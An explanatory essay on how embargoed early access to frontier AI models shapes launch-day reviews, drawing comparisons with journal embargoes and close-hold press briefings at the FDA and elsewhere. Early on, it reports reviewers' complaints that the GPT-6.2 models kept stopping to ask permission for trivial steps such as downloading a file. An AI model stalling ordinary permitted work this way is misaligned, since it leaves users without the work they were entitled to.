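# How embargoed early access shapes independent commentary on frontier AI releases

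## What early access is and what the recipient agrees to

Early access means using an AI model, or receiving information about it, before the public can. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) give it to chosen journalists, commentators, benchmark groups, safety evaluators, governments and customers, usually with conditions. The best-known condition is the embargo, an agreement to publish nothing about the model until a set time. These conditions matter because, in the first hours after a launch, most people can read only the company's announcement and what the early users wrote.

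### The order of a launch

In a typical launch, the company lets outsiders test a checkpoint weeks or days before release. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during or after training, and it may differ from the public version. The company also briefs reporters under embargo. It then announces the model and publishes a system card, its own report on what the model can do and what risks the company found. The embargo lifts, and the first outside reviews appear within hours. Everyone else may have to wait a little for access. According to Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026), a company usually announces its model, opens it to developers or subscribers, and then widens access gradually. The last step is general availability, when any customer can use the released model.

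OpenAI, for example, let several well-known technology commentators try GPT-6.2 before releasing it on 17 November 2026, and many of them published their reviews on launch day (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release*). The model came in two versions, Astra for hard projects and Sol for everyday work. Paying subscribers on several plans and developers building their own software could use both versions straight away (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

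Some people seem to have had the model earlier without agreeing to anything. The Chinese reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了*, wrote that from about 1 November users were reporting that OpenAI had quietly switched them to the new Sol, and that the same thing later happened to the reviewer. To check, they told the model not to search the web and asked whether it knew of Fable 5, which Anthropic, a rival company, released in June. OpenAI's previous models did not know of it. Anyone who gets a model this way has made no promises about it, but also has no confirmation of what they are using.

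Private testing may soon begin earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

### Who gets in, and what they want from it

Journalists want to have an accurate story ready when the news breaks. Independent commentators want that too, and they also have an audience to build. On 3 September, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (2026), a 19-minute read on OpenAI's previous flagship, with a sponsor's advertisement at the top and a sign-up box for future reviews. There is nothing improper in that. A review benefits its writer most while readers are still deciding whether to try the model, and a commentator without early access misses some of that period.

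Benchmark groups, which score models on common tests or by public vote, want to cover new models promptly, and companies want their scores early. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, accepts private variants of unreleased models. Under the policy in its *Our response*, any developer can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for.

Safety evaluators get early access so they can find dangers while the company can still address them. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to use its next frontier models. They could build tests for dangerous capabilities or controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. OpenAI presented the programme as an addition to its formal testing, which already involved government institutes in the United States and Britain. In June 2026 the US government went well beyond testing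 and began approving which customers could have new models first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Customers have the most practical motive, since they sell products built on the model and want those products working on the day it comes out. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four customers tested Claude Opus 4.6 during early access: the legal AI company Harvey, the shopping platform Shopify, and the app-building services bolt.new and Lovable. Harvey asked experienced lawyers to try it on legal tasks and ran its own benchmark, on which the model scored 90.2%. Lovable's engineers built apps to learn where it failed. Anthropic says such customers' feedback directly shapes the version it releases. The article's quotations come from their praise. Anthropic wrote that some of the feedback was less than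 glowing, but gave no example of a fault.

Some people outside all these groups would like to be in them. The essay *Model access for third parties* adds forecasters who track AI capabilities and the foundations that fund work on AI. In most of these groups, the company chooses who gets in, which can matter even if every recipient is honest. A company that invites people who tend to like its products will get kinder reviews on average than one that invites a random sample of users, and promising editorial freedom doesn't remove this selection effect.

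### The conditions

AI companies seldom publish the terms on which they brief reporters. Some of the clearest evidence comes from one blogger, the software developer Simon Willison, who lists what companies give him in connection with his writing. When the chip maker NVIDIA sent him a small desktop computer for AI work to review, its only condition was an embargo date. NVIDIA asked for no editorial input, and Willison said he wouldn't have granted any. Microsoft invited him to Seattle for an event previewing a coding tool and paid for his flight, his hotel and some dinners, but not for his time. For OpenAI's preview of GPT-5 in 2025, he signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information, and was paid for a couple of hours of filmed testing. These are one careful person's arrangements, and two of the four products he disclosed early access to in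 2025 were coding tools rather than models, but they show how much the terms vary from one invitation to the next.

The main difference between an embargo and an NDA is that an embargo lifts at a known hour, while an NDA sometimes has no end date, so a tester may hold a finding that never becomes public. Cutts (2026) explains in *What is research journal embargo?* that a science reporter can normally show an embargoed paper to an outside expert in confidence and ask for an opinion. A close-hold embargo forbids this, so the reporter has to write the first story without consulting anyone the source didn't supply.

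Pre-publication review goes further than either, since it gives the company a right to read, cut or approve the text before it appears. Payment and travel don't give the company that right, but they create a material connection, a tie between reviewer and company that an audience would want to know about when judging the review.

Customers also sign ordinary commercial contracts. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, pre-release services are temporary, are provided "as-is," and may not be fit for use in a finished product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* include a confidentiality clause and forbid customers from reverse engineering the service or using it to build a competing product. Both documents cover Anthropic's business customers generally and are not early-access agreements. A company can add stricter terms for the few who get a model first.

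The version a recipient tests may also differ from the one released. The reviews of GPT-6.2 were harsh. Shumer called both versions "essentially unusable", mostly because they kept stopping to ask permission for trivial steps such as downloading a file. The next day Thibault Sottiaux, a product lead at OpenAI, replied that the company had given a few people access "a while ago" and had changed a lot in the last three or four days, and that he was fairly sure nobody had retested. Dan Shipper, one of the reviewers, answered that his company had been testing during those days, had seen no message about any changes, and would have started from scratch if it had. Wright reported both sides, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to his outlet's request for comment.

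Both men may have been right. Either way, someone reading the launch-day reviews could not tell how closely they described the product on sale, and OpenAI had an explanation for its bad reviews that outsiders could not easily check. Later evidence gives that explanation little support. Ten days after launch, with the released model in wide use, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that most feedback on Astra was still negative. The late changes may have helped, but they can't fully explain the bad reviews.

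Early access also comes with limited time, whether or not the limit is written down. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. METR, a research organisation that tests how well models can act on their own, had an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks on GPT-5. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic's customers were testing in "war rooms". Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access to that model, gave no formal assessment of it because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. These figures work better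 as illustrations than as an industry average, because many companies disclose no testing period and an AI model did most of the compiling, which miclchen only spot-checked.

The last condition appears in no contract. A recipient who wants to see the next model early has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Cutts warns that science journals withdraw access from reporters who break an embargo, but nobody has published an equivalent rule about harsh reviews, so commentators can only guess how one would affect their access. Some evidently criticize anyway. Shumer wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra "won me back", and praised it for getting on with the work without constantly asking permission. In November he was among the early testers again, and harshly criticized its successor for doing the opposite. That is good evidence that one invited reviewer felt free to change his mind.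 It is weak evidence about others, who may have toned down their reviews, because a softened review looks much like a sincere one.

### Framing, timing and independence

These conditions could affect the *framing*, *timing* and *independence* of the first public assessments. Framing is which questions and comparisons an assessment adopts. Timing is when informed criticism can appear. Independence is the reviewer's freedom to choose the method, which findings to report and how to word them.

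Framing is the easiest to overlook, because a text can be accurate in every sentence and still focus on what the company wants discussed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as "a new standard for professional work" and puts safety near the end, just before pricing. Its charts mostly plot performance against the cost of each task. 数字生命卡兹克 thought OpenAI did this because it could not beat Anthropic's Claude models on ability alone. Mowshowitz thought the charts were somewhat selected to flatter, and pointed to one that showed Anthropic's rival Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting for no reason he could see.

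In a short news story, Keverenge led with efficiency, calling the release a "cheaper upgrade" in the headline, before turning to the testers' complaints. The invited reviewers mostly asked whether the model was good to work with, and several compared it unfavourably with Anthropic's. In this case, the people with early access departed further from the company's framing than a news report did, though this was only one launch, and an unusually badly received one.

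The table shows which outcome each condition could plausibly affect. For AI, there is little direct measurement of whether these effects occur in practice.

| Condition | Outcome at stake | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Set publication time | Timing | Criticism waits for the company's chosen hour, then can appear at once |
| Ban on outside comment | Framing, timing | First stories lack a second opinion; experts respond later |
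| Pre-publication review | Independence, framing | The company can cut findings or change the wording |
| Payment or travel | Independence | The reviewer may soften the words |
| Particular checkpoint | Independence | The company picks what the reviewer tests; findings may not fit the released model |
| Short testing window | Independence, timing | Only quick methods fit; slower findings arrive after launch |
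| Hope of another invitation | Independence, framing | The reviewer may leave out a harsh finding or an awkward comparison |

### The case for early access

The obvious argument for early access is that testing takes time. Willison (2026) had no early access to Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and wrote *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* after about five and a half hours of use. Some faults take longer than a day to show. According to Keverenge, one early tester of GPT-6.2 spent days trying to improve a piece of software with it and ended up with something that performed worse. Nobody who started at release could have reported that on launch day. Some strengths also take time to test. Shumer's September review covered a simulated civilization and a large video-game version of New York, both of which required very long runs. A drawback was that he wrote before he knew the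 price, which matters a good deal for a model that used what he called "enormous amounts" of tokens on such projects.

Without early access, the company's announcement would be more or less the only account of the model for the first hours after launch, or the first reviews would be hasty. An embargo that ends at launch delays early testers' criticism but lets them have it ready when people begin deciding whether to pay for the model. A ban on publishing for a week after launch would be much harder to defend.

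The other argument comes from science journalism. Being first matters a lot in news, and reporters who rush make mistakes. If everyone must publish at the same hour, Cutts argues, nobody gains by rushing, and the source also gets more accurate coverage. She is lukewarm about the system and finds the deadlines on embargoed papers very tight. The argument applies only partly to AI, because the shared deadline binds only the people inside the embargo. Everyone else starts when it lifts and has to compete with reviews that took days to prepare.

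A shared deadline may also keep reviewers from copying one another. Anthropic reports that, during tests of Claude Opus 4.6, staff at bolt.new held back their first impressions to avoid biasing their colleagues. An embargo can have a similar effect on reviewers who don't know each other, because they can't read each other's verdicts before writing. If several then report the same fault within hours of launch, as the early testers of GPT-6.2 did, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had spent a week reading each other's posts.

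## Medical and scientific journal embargoes

Scientific journals have given reporters early copies of papers under embargo for about a century, and researchers have studied the effects of these embargoes more closely than those of AI embargoes. Their findings apply to AI only by analogy. Journals and AI companies both choose what to promote, supply a summary and set the time when the news can be published. But a journal promotes other people's work after outside experts have reviewed it, while an AI company promotes its own.

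### How the system works

*Nature* and its sister journals follow a weekly routine, which their publisher, Springer Nature, describes in *Information for press and public information officers*. About a week before publication, each journal sends registered journalists a press release. Editors and press officers write short summaries of the papers they consider most newsworthy. Journalists get the authors' contact details and can read the full papers on a password-protected site. They then have a few days to interview the authors and other researchers. Unlike many early testers of AI models, the journalists work from the complete and final version of each paper.

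The hour at which an embargo lifts varies by publisher. PLOS's *Embargo Policy* sets it at 2 p.m. Eastern time on the day of publication. The Royal Society chose one minute past midnight, British time, for papers due on 19 August 2026. In 2020 PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, normally used 3 p.m. on Monday for all its articles, whatever day they came out. How early reporters get the material also varies. According to EurekAlert! (2018), a website that distributes embargoed material from many journals and universities, press officers can send reporters a release up to two weeks early, but the *Science* journals allow only four days. The Council of Science Editors' *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media* treats three to five days as reasonable.

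The penalty for breaking an embargo can fall on a whole newspaper. In December 1998, an editor at Britain's *Daily Express* told a science reporter to break the embargo on a paper about cloned cattle. Lewis (1999) recounted in *Journal Embargoes* that EurekAlert! cut off the newspaper, five of its reporters and two freelancers for six months.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* imposed the same penalty on Reuters in 1988, in a much less clear-cut case. About 36 hours before the journal's embargo on a study ended, Reuters reported the study's finding that aspirin could prevent heart attacks. The agency maintained that one of its business reporters had found the story independently and knew nothing of the embargo, but the journal's editor, Arnold Relman, stopped sending it early copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reuters Challenges Medical Periodical’s Rules on News Stories*. Reuters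 replied that, without an agreement, it had no reason to respect future embargoes. Decades later, Reuters broke an embargo on two studies presented at a cardiology meeting, and the journal imposed no sanction, according to Embargo Watch's *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*.

Journals need coverage, so they have a reason to be lenient with large news organizations. Robert Lee Hotz, a science reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, raised this suspicion at the workshop Lewis described. He also complained that embargoed medical papers had leaked to stock analysts, who could profit from them while reporters kept quiet.

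### Where embargoes came from

Journalists asked for embargoed access to journal papers. In the 1920s, newspapers and news agencies began to employ science editors, who wanted advance copies so they could understand difficult papers before writing about them. By the 1950s, most elite journals were sending out copies under embargo, according to Cartwright in *Mind the hack*.

The journalist Vincent Kiernan, the best-known critic of the embargo system, gives a similar account. For his book *Embargoed Science* (2006), he surveyed 25 daily newspapers and interviewed reporters. In an essay drawn from the book and published by the American Physical Society, he wrote that early science reporters wanted researchers' cooperation and promised accuracy in return, "as the researchers defined accuracy". He argued that reporters helped create any stranglehold journals now have on them.

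Reporters have sometimes negotiated embargo terms. The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated the safety of recombinant DNA, planned to admit only reporters from *Science* and *Nature*. Other reporters objected, and about 16 got in by agreeing to publish nothing until the three-day meeting ended. They received briefings twice a day. Usually, however, the journal sets one set of terms, which each reporter can only accept or decline.

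People often confuse embargoes, which bind reporters for a few days, with the Ingelfinger rule, which applies to authors. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would reject any manuscript already published elsewhere. *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (Altman, 1996) explains that many other medical journals adopted the rule. It affects authors from the moment they submit a paper, perhaps months before it appears, because talking to a reporter might count as publishing first.

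Journal rules also affected scientists they did not yet cover. Leifert (2002) was the public information manager of the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society that publishes its own journals without embargoes. In *Who Broke the Embargo?*, he said that the society had cancelled press conferences at its meetings because key scientists had papers under consideration at *Nature* or *Science*, and that some scientists declined to take part because they might one day submit a paper to one of them.

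Both kinds of restriction played a part in a well-known mistake. In June 2000, about a week before *Science* planned to publish the research, the website NASA Watch reported that pictures from a spacecraft implied water on the surface of Mars. The BBC's David Whitehouse followed with a story about brackish water seeping from below the surface. The pictures showed only traces of springs that might have been two million years old. Whitehouse had found the story without an advance copy and was free to publish it, but he couldn't check it with the scientists. For that reason, Cartwright puts more of the blame on the Ingelfinger rule, though the mistake could also be taken as an argument for embargoes, since the reporters who hurried got it wrong.

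The rule has weakened because most journals now accept papers already posted as preprints, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Science highlighted by journalism*. Springer Nature lets authors answer reporters' questions about a preprint but strongly discourages them from seeking coverage before the final paper appears.

### The dispute over embargoes

The usual defence of embargoes is that they make coverage more accurate. Kiernan surveyed the editors of 120 medical journals, and 67% of those who answered said they regularly gave reporters embargoed press material. *Research articles promoted in embargo e-mails receive higher citations and altmetrics* (Lemke, Brede and colleagues, 2021) reports that these editors most often justified the embargo by saying that it made coverage coincide with publication and improved its quality. Relman also argued that doctors should be able to read a study before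 their patients ask about it, and he thought that premature news could damage public health.

Kiernan answers that other reporters cover Supreme Court decisions and tax bills, which can be just as technical, without days of private preparation. He also doubts that science reporters use the extra time well. A reporter with bad habits will make the same mistakes in a week as in a day, he argues, and may spend most of that week on other stories. The comparison with court reporters shows that journalists can manage without embargoes, but it leaves open whether they make more mistakes without them.

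Embargoes let slow reporters compete on level terms with fast ones, which helps small newsrooms. David Dickson, who edited SciDev.Net, a website on science in developing countries, told Cartwright that science journalists there face much greater hurdles than those in rich countries, and he encouraged trainee press officers to use embargoes. Whitehouse thought the idea of equal access ridiculous, since journalists are supposed to compete. Access is also equal only for people on the list. The *New England Journal* at one point stopped giving early copies to publications for physicians, then reversed the decision after questions from the news media, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NEJM rescinds ban on embargoed physician-focused publications*.

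Kiernan's main complaint is that embargoes narrow what reporters cover. He told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science* that, out of thousands of journals, reporters follow perhaps 30 or 40, the ones with embargoes. Chasing each week's apparent breakthroughs, he argued, leaves them little time to investigate fraud or failed research. He would end the system and let everyone discuss a paper as soon as peer review is complete.

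Leifert described how this reinforces itself. News editors know their competitors will run the embargoed stories, so they set aside space for them. They then assume these stories cover the week's most important research, and they make it so by giving them prominence. By the late 1990s, the *Washington Post* was keeping space for embargoed papers in its Wednesday, Thursday and Friday editions.

Even editors who keep embargoes admit that the practice works as advertising. In one week of November 2005, readers downloaded a *PLoS Biology* paper on the songs of male mice more than 40,000 times after newspapers around the world covered it. The lead author was proud of the work but called the attention disproportionate. Writing for the journal in *Science in the News*, Parthasarathy (2006) said that embargoes amount to free marketing and that the moment when a finding becomes news is "somewhat arbitrary".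 The journal still kept its embargoes, partly because anyone could read the paper for free once the news broke.

Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, attacked embargoes more loudly at a science journalism conference in 2009, though he had used them himself for 14 years. He accused reporters of confusing "reproduction with communication" by repeating biased press releases, and said that embargoes let journals dictate to the institutions that had done the research. Yong (2009) reported the debate in *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* and thought that both Horton and Kiernan had confused the embargo, which is only a time limit, with the press release. Reporters who copy press releases do so mainly because they have too many stories and too little time, and they would still have both problems without embargoes. When pressed, Kiernan conceded that the real problem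 was the competitive system in which journalists work.

Other speakers also thought the critics were exaggerating the problem. Geoff Watts of BBC radio called embargoes a "minor technicality". Mark Henderson, then science editor of *The Times*, said the Ingelfinger rule did more harm because it made scientists afraid to talk before any embargo had begun. ScienceBlog's *Embargoes* had made a similar case against Kiernan, calling the system a convenience rather than a conspiracy. It added that many overworked doctors learn about new research from the news, and that embargoes give this news some order. If so, a journal's choice of which papers to promote matters more.

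Yong wanted to keep embargoes because they produce more science coverage overall. Important findings would get into newspapers anyway, but a study of how sticklebacks learn probably wouldn't. Kiernan agrees that there would be fewer such stories without embargoes but considers that an improvement, so here the two disagree more about the purpose of science journalism than about the effects of embargoes.

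The aspirin study shows how hard it can be to measure the harm done by an embargo. The researchers stopped their trial of 22,000 doctors on 18 December 1987 because aspirin was clearly working, and the journal's embargo ran until 27 January. One of the doctors in the trial, Herbert Scheinberg, said that people with heart disease could have started taking aspirin six weeks earlier, and accused the researchers of keeping quiet at the journal's request. Relman said that experts had to scrutinize the findings first. The embargo on reporters can account for only the last few days of those six weeks, and peer review, publication and the researchers' silence took up the rest.

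### Does promotion bring attention, or do editors pick winners?

In 2021, Lemke and colleagues compared how much attention had gone to articles that journals promoted in embargo e-mails and to articles that did not appear in those e-mails. They found 715 promoted articles from 2016 and 2017 in 2,638 e-mails collected by the Science Media Center Germany, a non-profit that helps journalists report on science. They matched each one with a random article from the same journal and month that had not appeared in the e-mails.

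| Attention per article | Promoted, mean | Control, mean | Promoted, median | Control, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions on Twitter | 114.8 | 24.2 | 33 | 9 |
| Mentions in mainstream media | 26.1 | 2.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Citations in other papers | 26.4 | 14.6 | 12 | 8 |

A few very popular papers raise the averages, and the gap in citations looks smaller when measured by medians. The gap in news coverage is large by either measure. Three quarters of the control articles had no mention in mainstream media, compared with 8% of the promoted ones.

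Editors promote the papers they expect to interest people, though, and those papers might have done better than others even without an e-mail. Comparing papers from the same journal doesn't solve this problem, because the editors are choosing among that journal's papers. One result does suggest that the e-mails matter. Promotion was more strongly associated with news coverage in less prominent journals than in prominent ones. The authors say this may be because reporters read the prominent journals anyway and need an e-mail to notice the others.

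Journal editors don't always consider the strongest science the most newsworthy. *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials* compared randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance, with observational studies, which usually provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. Six leading medical journals issued press releases for 34 of 70 observational studies but only 10 of 56 trials. Editorials, which journals publish for their scientific readers, accompanied trials more often. Across those six journals and the *New England Journal*, 69% of the trials had one, compared with 48% of the observational studies.

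An older study came closer to separating publicity from quality. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, compared *New England Journal* articles from 1979 that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles from the same issues. The covered articles received 73% more scientific citations in their first year and stayed ahead for a decade. A strike in 1978 helped test whether the newspaper was simply good at spotting important papers. The *Times* sold no copies for three months, but its staff still chose medical papers to cover in a reduced edition, produced for the record, that hardly anyone could read. The papers they chose in that period gained no such advantage in citations.

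Phillips concluded that coverage itself brought the extra citations, according to a press release from UCSD (1991) that was embargoed until 6 p.m. the evening before publication. The strike is good evidence that publicity matters, though three months of one newspaper is a small test. Kiernan later studied 24 newspapers and three television networks and found that the *Times* had no clear effect of its own after he accounted for the other coverage. Publicity probably explains part of the gap that Lemke and colleagues found, but nobody knows how much.

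### Where exaggeration comes from

If the summary sent with a paper affects how reporters describe it, the journal or university influences the framing of the coverage as well as its timing. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 news stories. Statements counted as exaggerated if they went further than anything in the paper. For instance, a paper might report that people who drink more wine have more cancer, while the press release says that wine increases the risk.

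| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it when the release had it | News stories with it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release, which scientists usually approve before it goes out. Exaggerated releases didn't get significantly more coverage. The study can't prove that reporters copied the exaggerations, since some papers may lead everyone who summarizes them to make the same mistake. A replication, also titled *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found much the same pattern for causal claims but inconsistent results for advice.

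Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) repeated their study of university press releases with 534 releases from journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and several *Nature* titles. They did so because journals send their own releases, rather than the universities', to their embargo lists. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports less exaggeration than in the university releases, with 23% of journal releases exaggerating advice and 21% exaggerating causal claims. When a journal's press release overstated a causal claim, 80% of news stories did too, compared with 26% when it didn't.

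The researchers also looked at caveats, such as a warning that a study can't establish cause. Only about one press release in seven included one. When a release did, the odds that a news story would include one were more than nine times higher, and the release was no less likely to get coverage. If AI reporting works the same way, a company that described a model's faults prominently in its announcement could expect the first news stories to mention more of them, without losing much publicity.

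Sometimes the exaggeration starts in the paper itself. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) studied 70 press releases about medical trials from EurekAlert!. They looked for spin, meaning wording that overemphasizes a treatment's benefits, for example by ignoring a disappointing main result and focusing on a better one for some subgroup. Spin appeared in 93% of the press releases when the conclusion of the paper's abstract contained it, compared with 17% when the conclusion didn't.

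They also found news coverage for 41 of the trials and took the longest story about each. Seventeen of those papers had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of them it reappeared in both the press release and the news. Press releases added their own spin in only three cases, and the news repeated it each time. Judging spin takes some interpretation, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately. The result is compatible with that of Sumner and colleagues, who used each paper as the baseline and so could not detect exaggeration it already contained.

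### What nobody has tested

None of these studies compares reporting with and without an embargo. The work on exaggeration and spin is about press releases, and a misleading press release would presumably mislead reporters just as much without an embargo. The strike study is about newspaper coverage. Lemke and colleagues measured what happens when a journal singles out a paper for promotion, but many of their control articles were probably embargoed too, since half of their sample came from PLOS, whose current policy embargoes all its articles, whether or not it promotes them.

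No published study appears to compare the accuracy of embargoed and unembargoed coverage, so the main argument for embargoes remains untested after a century. Such a study would be difficult because journals with embargoes also tend to be more famous and to publish different kinds of research. The *New England Journal* has embargoes but issues no press releases, so comparing news coverage of its papers with coverage of papers in similar journals could at least help separate the effects of embargoes from those of press releases.

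*Characteristics of Medical Research News Reported on Front Pages of Newspapers* examined 317 front-page stories about preliminary findings. Only 18% warned readers that the findings were preliminary or unpublished, and the research behind 55% was still unpublished three years later. This supports waiting for peer review, but not necessarily an embargo, since journals could require the wait without one.

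Kiernan's complaint that reporters chase the latest finding also has some support. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* found that newspapers covered 13.1% of initial studies of a question but only 2.4% of later ones. In research on topics other than lifestyle, the preference for initial findings was clear in ordinary journals but not statistically significant among 83 papers in the most prestigious ones. If embargoes were the main cause, the preference should be clearer in the prestigious journals, because reporters follow those journals' embargoed papers most closely. With so few papers, however, this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

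The evidence about embargoes themselves is mostly testimony, and it concerns timing and attention rather than accuracy. Leifert had newspaper clippings to prove that reporters covered his society's journals without an embargo, but he envied the newspaper space that *Science* and *Nature* could count on every week. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology puts accepted papers online immediately. Some university press officers refused to promote its papers because they could not be embargoed, according to the society's *An open letter to press officers who won’t promote unembargoed research papers*.

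## Embargoes that forbid outside comment

A close-hold embargo bars reporters from seeking outside comment until the embargo lifts. The best-documented examples come from science and government, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an AI company gives reporters only a briefing and a document. It is weaker when people get early access to the model, because they can at least test it, even under an NDA.

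### The Séralini paper

In September 2012 Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, published a two-year study of rats that ate a genetically modified maize made by Monsanto. His team reported that the rats developed many more tumours and died earlier than the control group. Journalists who wanted the paper in advance had to sign a confidentiality agreement. *Nature*, which was not given early access but saw a copy of the agreement, reported that it barred them from discussing the paper with other scientists before the embargo ended. A journalist whose early disclosure called the study's release into question would owe damages equal to the cost of the study, "several million euros".

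Other scientists could have pointed out weaknesses in the study's design. The team used only ten rats of each sex in each treatment group. For studies of this length, international guidelines recommend at least 20 for toxicity tests and at least 50 for cancer tests. The team also chose a strain of rat that often develops tumours without treatment. According to the supplier, only a third of the males and fewer than half of the females live for two years. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that the tumour findings were probably due to chance. Séralini agreed that more rats would have helped, but said that he had not designed the study to look for tumours and that he believed the results. The journal later retracted the paper, and the team republished it elsewhere.

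A toxicologist could have spotted the small groups from the methods section alone. Some in Britain did so in time for the first stories, but only because other people had bent or broken the embargo rules. The day before publication, several uneasy journalists tipped off the Science Media Centre, a British organization that collects scientists' comments for reporters. The journalists couldn't supply the paper and knew little about its contents. A French magazine then broke the embargo, which gave outside scientists a few extra hours. The Centre approached more than fifty academics and published every response it received, all of them critical. Some people later complained that these scientists had spent only three hours on the paper. Tom Sheldon replied on the Centre's website that the embargo would have left them even less time.

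Sheldon says that British broadcasters barely touched the story, that newspapers ran short and heavily qualified pieces, and that the coverage was far better than in France. He was judging his own organization's work, and the two countries' newspapers may have differed for other reasons. But the case shows that outside experts needed only a few hours to find serious faults, and that the agreement would have kept those faults out of the first stories if everyone had obeyed it.

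### The BICEP2 announcement

In March 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics announced that BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, had detected signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. About a dozen reporters got the news early, on looser terms than Séralini's. They could consult outside scientists, but only those who had already seen the papers, and the center supplied a list of names. Christine Pulliam, its media manager, said of the papers that "we didn't want them shared unduly".

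Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, a 2016 investigation by the journalist Charles Seife, reports that everyone on the list was a theorist. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust, and Seife argues that only an experimentalist was likely to see the flaw. His claim is plausible but hard to prove, because a theorist could have asked about dust and an experimentalist reading the papers in a hurry could have missed it.

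The list probably affected the framing of the stories, though. Theorists can explain what gravitational waves would tell us about the early universe, but people who build or run such instruments are better able to judge whether the telescope had really seen any. In one respect an approved list can mislead readers more than a complete ban, because the story quotes people outside the team and so appears to have been checked. Michael Lemonick, who covered the announcement for *Time*, said he "felt like a fool" in retrospect.

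### The FDA's briefings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and tobacco, used close-hold embargoes for several years. Much of what we know about them comes from emails and memos that Seife obtained through records requests and a lawsuit.

On 19 January 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced changes to how it clears medical devices for sale. It had given reporters the details early under embargo, and Reuters asked whether they could seek outside reactions. Karen Riley, an FDA official, replied to reporters that "YOU CANNOT call around and get comment" before the embargo lifted at 1 p.m. She added, in an email quoted by the news site IVN, that doing so "would effectively break the embargo". Ivan Oransky, who writes the blog Embargo Watch, objected that under such terms "journalists become stenographers". The Association of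 Health Care Journalists complained to the FDA.

The agency gave way. AHCJ's *FDA creates embargo policy in response to reporter concerns* reports that the FDA said it had never had an embargo policy, met journalists and journal editors, and wrote one that June. The policy let reporters show embargoed material to outsiders and ask for their opinions, as long as the outsiders agreed to keep the embargo too. It also limited the agency's embargoes to subjects unrelated to regulation or enforcement. Embargo Watch put the FDA on its honour roll.

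Two years later, officials were again planning to control whom reporters could consult. An internal memo from July 2013, about monitoring arsenic in food, proposed giving key reporters early interviews to "set the tone of the story from the outset", but letting them contact only third parties whom the FDA had already briefed. The memo also discussed asking people and organizations to speak in support of the announcement. Seife described the memo in Scientific American's *In Washington Speak, Censorship Is Called “Transparency”*, but could not establish whether these supporters were the same third parties.

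In January 2014, FDA officials planned the launch of an advertising campaign against teenage smoking. They assumed the launch would get coverage and wrote in their plan that a briefing would offer "an opportunity to shape the news stories". The plan explicitly barred reporters from contacting anyone outside the FDA for comment. The guest list had ten names on it. They worked for two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), for the television networks CNN, ABC and NBC, for the public radio network NPR, and for three newspapers, *USA Today*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

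The briefing took place on 3 February. The next day all the invited outlets except the *New York Times* ran stories. Only NPR and CNN included a reaction from outside the agency. NPR published hours after the others, and CNN added the reaction in a midday update. CBS used a two-month-old quotation from the head of another federal health agency. Scientific American complained that none of the stories addressed whether the campaign would work, even though many like it had failed.

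The FDA's anti-smoking campaign may well have worked. An FDA official testified in Seife's lawsuit that it had kept about 350,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016 (FindLaw, *Seife v. United States Food and Drug Administration*). But nobody could have known that on launch day, and an outside expert would have been the obvious person to ask whether it was likely to work.

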